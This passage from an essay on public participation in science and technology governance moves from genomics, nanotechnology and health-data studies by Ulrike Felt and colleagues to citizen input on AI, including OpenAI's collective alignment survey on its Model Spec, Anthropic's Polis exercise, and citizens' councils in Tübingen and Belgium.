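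Their clearest example is British Columbia, where the provincial legislature created an assembly of 160 randomly selected citizens to recommend an electoral system. The assembly proposed a new system, which went to a referendum in 2005 because the government had promised in advance to hold one on any proposed change. The proposal fell short of the 60% it needed.

Goodin and Dryzek also describe Danish consensus conferences in the late 1980s that influenced parliament to limit genetic screening by employers and insurers. They concede that nobody can prove parliament would have decided differently without the conferences. They deliberately chose successful cases because, they say, failures are all too easy to find, so their examples show that influence is possible but not how common it is. Nine years later, Michels and Binnema (2015) still found little evidence on the question, and what they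 found suggested that the impact on policy was low.

Goodin and Dryzek count giving a policy legitimacy as a form of influence, but the Round Table participants feared being used for exactly this purpose.

In a more recent case, about three quarters of a French citizens' convention of 184 people supported some form of assisted dying in 2023. In May 2025 the National Assembly voted 305 to 199 at first reading for a bill to allow it. Unlike the Austrian panel, the convention was giving an opinion the government had asked for. But the national ethics committee had already said that assisted dying could be acceptable before the convention met, so it is hard to say how much the citizens added. The debate was also old and the positions were firm, which by Hennen's first condition should have made resonance unlikely. An official mandate may therefore matter more than an open debate, though one country's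 experience isn't enough to establish this.

### Participation without an invitation

All these exercises are invited participation, which an institution organises. Citizens can also start participating themselves, by protesting, campaigning or funding research, which is called uninvited participation. Wehling (2012), in *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, argues that this is often more effective. Patient associations for rare diseases, for example, collect knowledge about symptoms and treatments, fund small projects and bring together research teams that did not know of each other. In nanotechnology, environmental and consumer organisations helped put health and environmental risks on the official research agenda.

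Unlike most lay panels, these groups are organised, know the subject, want something specific and keep going for years. Citizen conferences prefer unaffiliated laypeople, who are the least able to press for their recommendations once the event is over. In Austria, the movement against the Zwentendorf nuclear plant had far more effect than either of the Vienna events.

Wehling draws mainly on successful groups, so his examples don't show how often uninvited participation works. He acknowledges that the leaders of a patient group may not speak for its ordinary members, and that pharmaceutical companies have funded some groups and used them for their own purposes. Patients who are poor or ashamed of their disease may have no association, so invited participation can still be useful for reaching people nobody has organised. Fochler recommends that organisers treat uninvited participation as part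 of how science is governed, and that they not present their own panel as the voice of the public. The Round Table participants were uneasy about silencing people who wanted to speak for themselves.

Felt has mostly tried to influence policy as an invited expert. In 2003, she, Fochler and Annina Müller wrote Universität Wien's *Wissenspolitik Gutachten* for the German parliament's office of technology assessment. The report compared dialogue between science, politics and the public in eight countries. In 2007, Felt and the British sociologist Brian Wynne led the writing of *Taking European Knowledge Society Seriously*, an expert group's report to the European Commission.

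The Commission was concerned about public unease with science, but the group argued that people were uneasy about particular innovations and the institutions that promoted them, rather than science in general. The group criticised an innovation policy driven by promises, in which scientists and companies announce a great future benefit and everyone else has to keep up. It asked the Commission to give more room to "collective experimentation", where users, patients and other concerned groups help develop a technology and decide what it is for. The Commission was no more obliged to follow this advice than the Austrian parliament was to follow its citizens' recommendations.

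## What do the studies imply for public participation in AI governance?

Felt has written about AI, though mainly about its physical side. Felt's publication list (2025) includes "Environmental Intelligence?!", a piece in the *Harvard Data Science Review* on the consequences of "Sidelining the Materiality of AI". The main title echoes that of an article by the philosopher Sabina Leonelli in the same journal. Anand (2025), in *Environmental Intelligence*, describes Leonelli's proposal as an alternative to the dominant models of AI, one centred on human values and care for the environment.

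Anastasia Nesbitt and Felt make a more specific argument about measuring the environmental burden of AI models in an April 2026 conference abstract, printed in *Controversies of AI Society*, edited by Gulbrandsen, Jensen and colleagues (2026). Researchers who measure this burden favour life cycle assessment, which should cover a product from mining to disposal. In practice, Nesbitt and Felt write, most of them count only the electricity a model uses and the carbon this emits, leaving out mining, water, working conditions and electronic waste. Large AI companies also help to shape the method. Nesbitt and Felt call this a "democratic issue", because whoever decides what the assessment covers also decides whose environment counts and what a good model is. They do not propose an engagement exercise as the remedy.

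Felt deals more directly with participation in a study of Vienna's "smart city" programme, which promised citizens a part in shaping a more digital city. In *Infrastructuring citizenry in Smart City Vienna*, Felt and Sepehr (2024) compare the policy with the participatory experiments that followed. They point to the limits of taking part through a project with a fixed end date when the change in the city is open-ended. They also find that these processes strongly shaped what being a citizen meant, which restates the 2010 argument in newer terms.

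### Citizens and their health data

In *Citizens in Search for a Place in the Digital Health Data Space*, Felt, Öchsner and Rae (2022) studied a digital health platform while engineers were still building it. The platform was a prototype from the EU-funded project Smart4Health, where people could collect their health data, share them with doctors and provide them for research. It was not an AI system, but it raised questions about data and control that AI also raises.

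Felt and colleagues held nine group discussions, one of them with physiotherapists, and 49 interviews and testing sessions with citizens, doctors, nurses and researchers. As in the nanotechnology workshops, the groups used cards, which divided the subject into situations such as registering, showing data to a doctor or deleting data.

Participants were generally open to the platform. They often compared it to online banking, and one who trusted a banking app could imagine trusting the platform too. But they wanted to know who ran it, who paid for it, and whether insurers or drug companies could gain access. Many wanted the servers in their own country, or at least in Europe. One participant complained that everybody talks about collecting and storing data, but "deletion is almost never talked about".

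Participants also objected to making patients upload and sort their own records. They said this would hand the health system's job to untrained people, which one participant called "a declaration of bankruptcy of the medical system". Others pointed out that the people with the most data to manage on the platform are often old and ill, and so least able to do this work.

Felt and colleagues conclude that such a platform has to be open about who is behind it and where data go, help people understand the infrastructure as well as the data, include people with different abilities, and avoid shifting responsibility from the collective to the individual. *Should I provide my health data for research?* (Oechsner, Rae and Felt, 2025), a later article on the same theme, adds that people's willingness to share can change over time and depends on what they expect in return, how they judge uncertain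 future uses, and whether those who hold the data continue to be open.

This exercise also gave its participants a role, as future users. The team turned the results into technical requirements for the platform, a much more direct way to influence design than the Austrian genetics events had. But it is easier to write a requirement for a delete button than to write one that captures the view that patients should not be doing this work at all. The team put that objection in the article, as advice to policymakers and developers. People who wanted nothing to do with digital health did not come, and Felt and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly spoke to people with some digital literacy and time to spare, some of whom had a connection to the project's medical activities.

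None of these works evaluates an exercise in which citizens discuss AI. Felt's own statements go no further than this, so any implications of the earlier studies for a chatbot survey or a citizens' council on AI are inferences, and Felt might not agree with them.

### A company asks about its chatbot

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to find out whether they agreed with the Model Spec. About a third lived in the United States. Everyone had to read English, though they could write in their own language.

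Each participant received between 5 and 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. For each prompt, they ranked four replies, explained their ranking, scored some ready-made criteria and wrote their own. They did not review the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same replies by the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

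The 80% is hard to interpret. If OpenAI compared the rankings pair by pair, a model that ranked at random would score 50%. OpenAI also acknowledges that its ranking model was trained on human preference data, so part of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In the automated one, a reasoning model proposed changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher saw that people would want a chatbot to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals for the next version, postponed some and set others aside. It did not ask the participants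 whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

This design gives each participant the role of a judge who works alone, without hearing what the other judges think. A participant who dislikes all four replies still has to rank one of them first. They can say so in the explanation, but their ranking enters the calculation like any other. They also have no moderator to argue with, unlike the woman at the discourse day who refused to turn her statement into a question.

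Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing" in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) and argued that much participation in AI is unrecognised labour. OpenAI's survey is open to this criticism because its participants ranked replies, which companies pay workers to do when training chatbots. But OpenAI used the rankings to question its own rules, and released the data so that others could check or reuse it.

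OpenAI justifies the exercise by arguing that no single institution should define ideal behaviour for everyone, and that a model's default settings are powerful even when users can change them. In February 2025, it was already running pilot studies of about this size and said it wanted much broader public input. *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents such feedback as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used".

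OpenAI's exercise achieved more uptake of participants' views than the 2003 panel in Vienna. That panel addressed a parliament that had not asked for its advice, whereas OpenAI owned the document and announced changes to it. But OpenAI also chose the prompts, interpreted the answers and decided which of them to act on. It says that proposals to change rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy were less likely to succeed.

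The handling of political content shows the problem best. Participants compared replies to one prompt at a time and did not have to consider the wider effects of a rule. In its internal review, OpenAI also considered whether looser rules could allow mass manipulation, and it concluded that larger changes needed more deliberation and expert input. The worry is sensible, but the survey was not designed to have participants weigh it, so OpenAI could reject their preferences for a reason they had never heard. A group that met for several days could have discussed mass persuasion and might have come to share the company's caution.

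Anthropic gave its participants more say over the questions. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to ask about 1,000 American adults which rules a chatbot should follow. Participants voted on short statements on the online platform Polis and added more than 1,100 of their own for others to vote on. This let them raise issues the organisers had overlooked, though the organisers still moderated the statements and had screened people for some familiarity with AI. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. The effect on a released model was small. In 2024 the company added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the rules for Claude 3.

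### Public bodies ask citizens

The University of Tübingen used a format much closer to the Round Table. According to its *"AI and Freedom" citizens' council* (2025), some 40 people from the German state of Baden-Württemberg met for four sessions in different places to discuss how science and society could work together to shape the future of AI research. The project team wanted to strengthen citizens' voice in the debate and find out what they would like to tell politicians and researchers.

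The question assumes that AI research will go ahead and that cooperation is the way to influence it. Someone who wanted less of this research, or none, would first have to dispute the question. People who meet four times can do that and persuade others to join them, unlike people who rank replies alone.

The council had less power than OpenAI to get its results acted on. A university can invite politicians to listen, but it can't make a ministry reply or a company change its model. The team acknowledged that the council's influence was limited. By Hennen's account of which exercises find resonance, the debate was open but the organiser had no recognised role in advising decision-makers.

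A government's invitation to participate does not guarantee influence over policy. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU Council, brought together 60 randomly selected residents for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe. EU negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, in December 2023. The panel's recommendations could therefore affect, at most, how officials applied the law or what policies followed it.

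### How far the comparison with genomics and nanotechnology holds

It is as hard to tell who is responsible for AI as it was for genomics. One company trains a model, another builds a product on it, and a hospital or a school buys the product. Participants in the health data study asked who would be responsible if something went wrong with the platform, and wanted to talk to a person rather than an automated system. The laypeople at the Round Table had also looked for someone responsible among scientists, journalists and officials. The health data study supports the comparison with AI better than the genomics work does because it concerned a digital system.

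Experts also define the issue early, often in decisions that look purely technical. In Gulbrandsen and colleagues' volume, Anna Schjøtt and Tobias Blanke describe a BBC team that builds recommender systems, the software that suggests what to watch or read next. The team had to decide which measurements counted and what score was good enough for release, and it adjusted the thresholds to balance competing aims within the organisation. An engagement exercise that starts after such choices are made will probably treat them as facts.

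Uncertainty is a more mixed case. Organisers can show people a chatbot's reply, which people can judge from their own experience, whereas the Round Table's organisers could not show participants the "fat pill". For AI that is already in use, this removes one of the main difficulties of upstream engagement. The difficulty remains for questions about how millions of such replies affect an election, or what future systems will be able to do. Surveys like OpenAI's are therefore suited to questions about replies people can judge for themselves, and councils like Tübingen's to questions about wider or future effects, which are the kind that genomics raised.

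A bigger difference is that companies can act directly. The Round Table scientists could say that others would decide how to use their findings, but OpenAI itself decides what its Model Spec contains, so participants who want a rule changed know whom to address. Felt and Fochler's participants would probably have welcomed that, but they also feared that someone would use their presence to justify decisions they could not influence. OpenAI says a key goal of its survey is greater legitimacy, and admits that a process with many automated parts may not provide enough. A company can also drop a rule as easily as it adopted it, so a change to the Model Spec gives the public less security than a change in the law.

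Online methods reach far more people than a seminar room in a laboratory. A thousand participants in 19 countries can reveal disagreements that 14 volunteers from Austria could not, but they are still not a sample of humanity, mainly because of the English requirement. A single round of rankings also fits poorly with Oechsner and colleagues' finding that people's positions on health data changed over time. In the Copenhagen volume, Anders Kristian Munk and Frederik Bay Jørgensen make a related criticism of debates about aligning AI with human values. They argue that people negotiate and interpret values when they meet, so a group does not hold them ready-made. If so, adding participants will not make up for giving them no chance to talk to each other.

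Wide use of AI also means that some people have already been harmed by it, and they can get involved without being invited. Antti Rannisto, in the same volume, recalls the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which biased automated decisions led to a political crisis and the government resigned in 2021. No engagement exercise on AI has had a comparable effect. But harm and unease do not always produce a public. In Finland, where Rannisto followed a public-sector AI team for 18 months, tensions seldom grew into open conflict, because the team presented its project in terms that different groups already valued.

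Other people encounter AI through a data centre near their home. In *How Data Centres Become a Problem*, Horn draws on fieldwork with Felt to examine disputes over data centres in Ireland and France, and asks which publics emerge from them. Data centres use a great deal of water and produce electronic waste, and Nesbitt and Felt find that most assessments of AI models omit both. Someone who objects to a nearby data centre has a clear stake in how AI develops, but could not have expressed it by ranking four replies from a chatbot.
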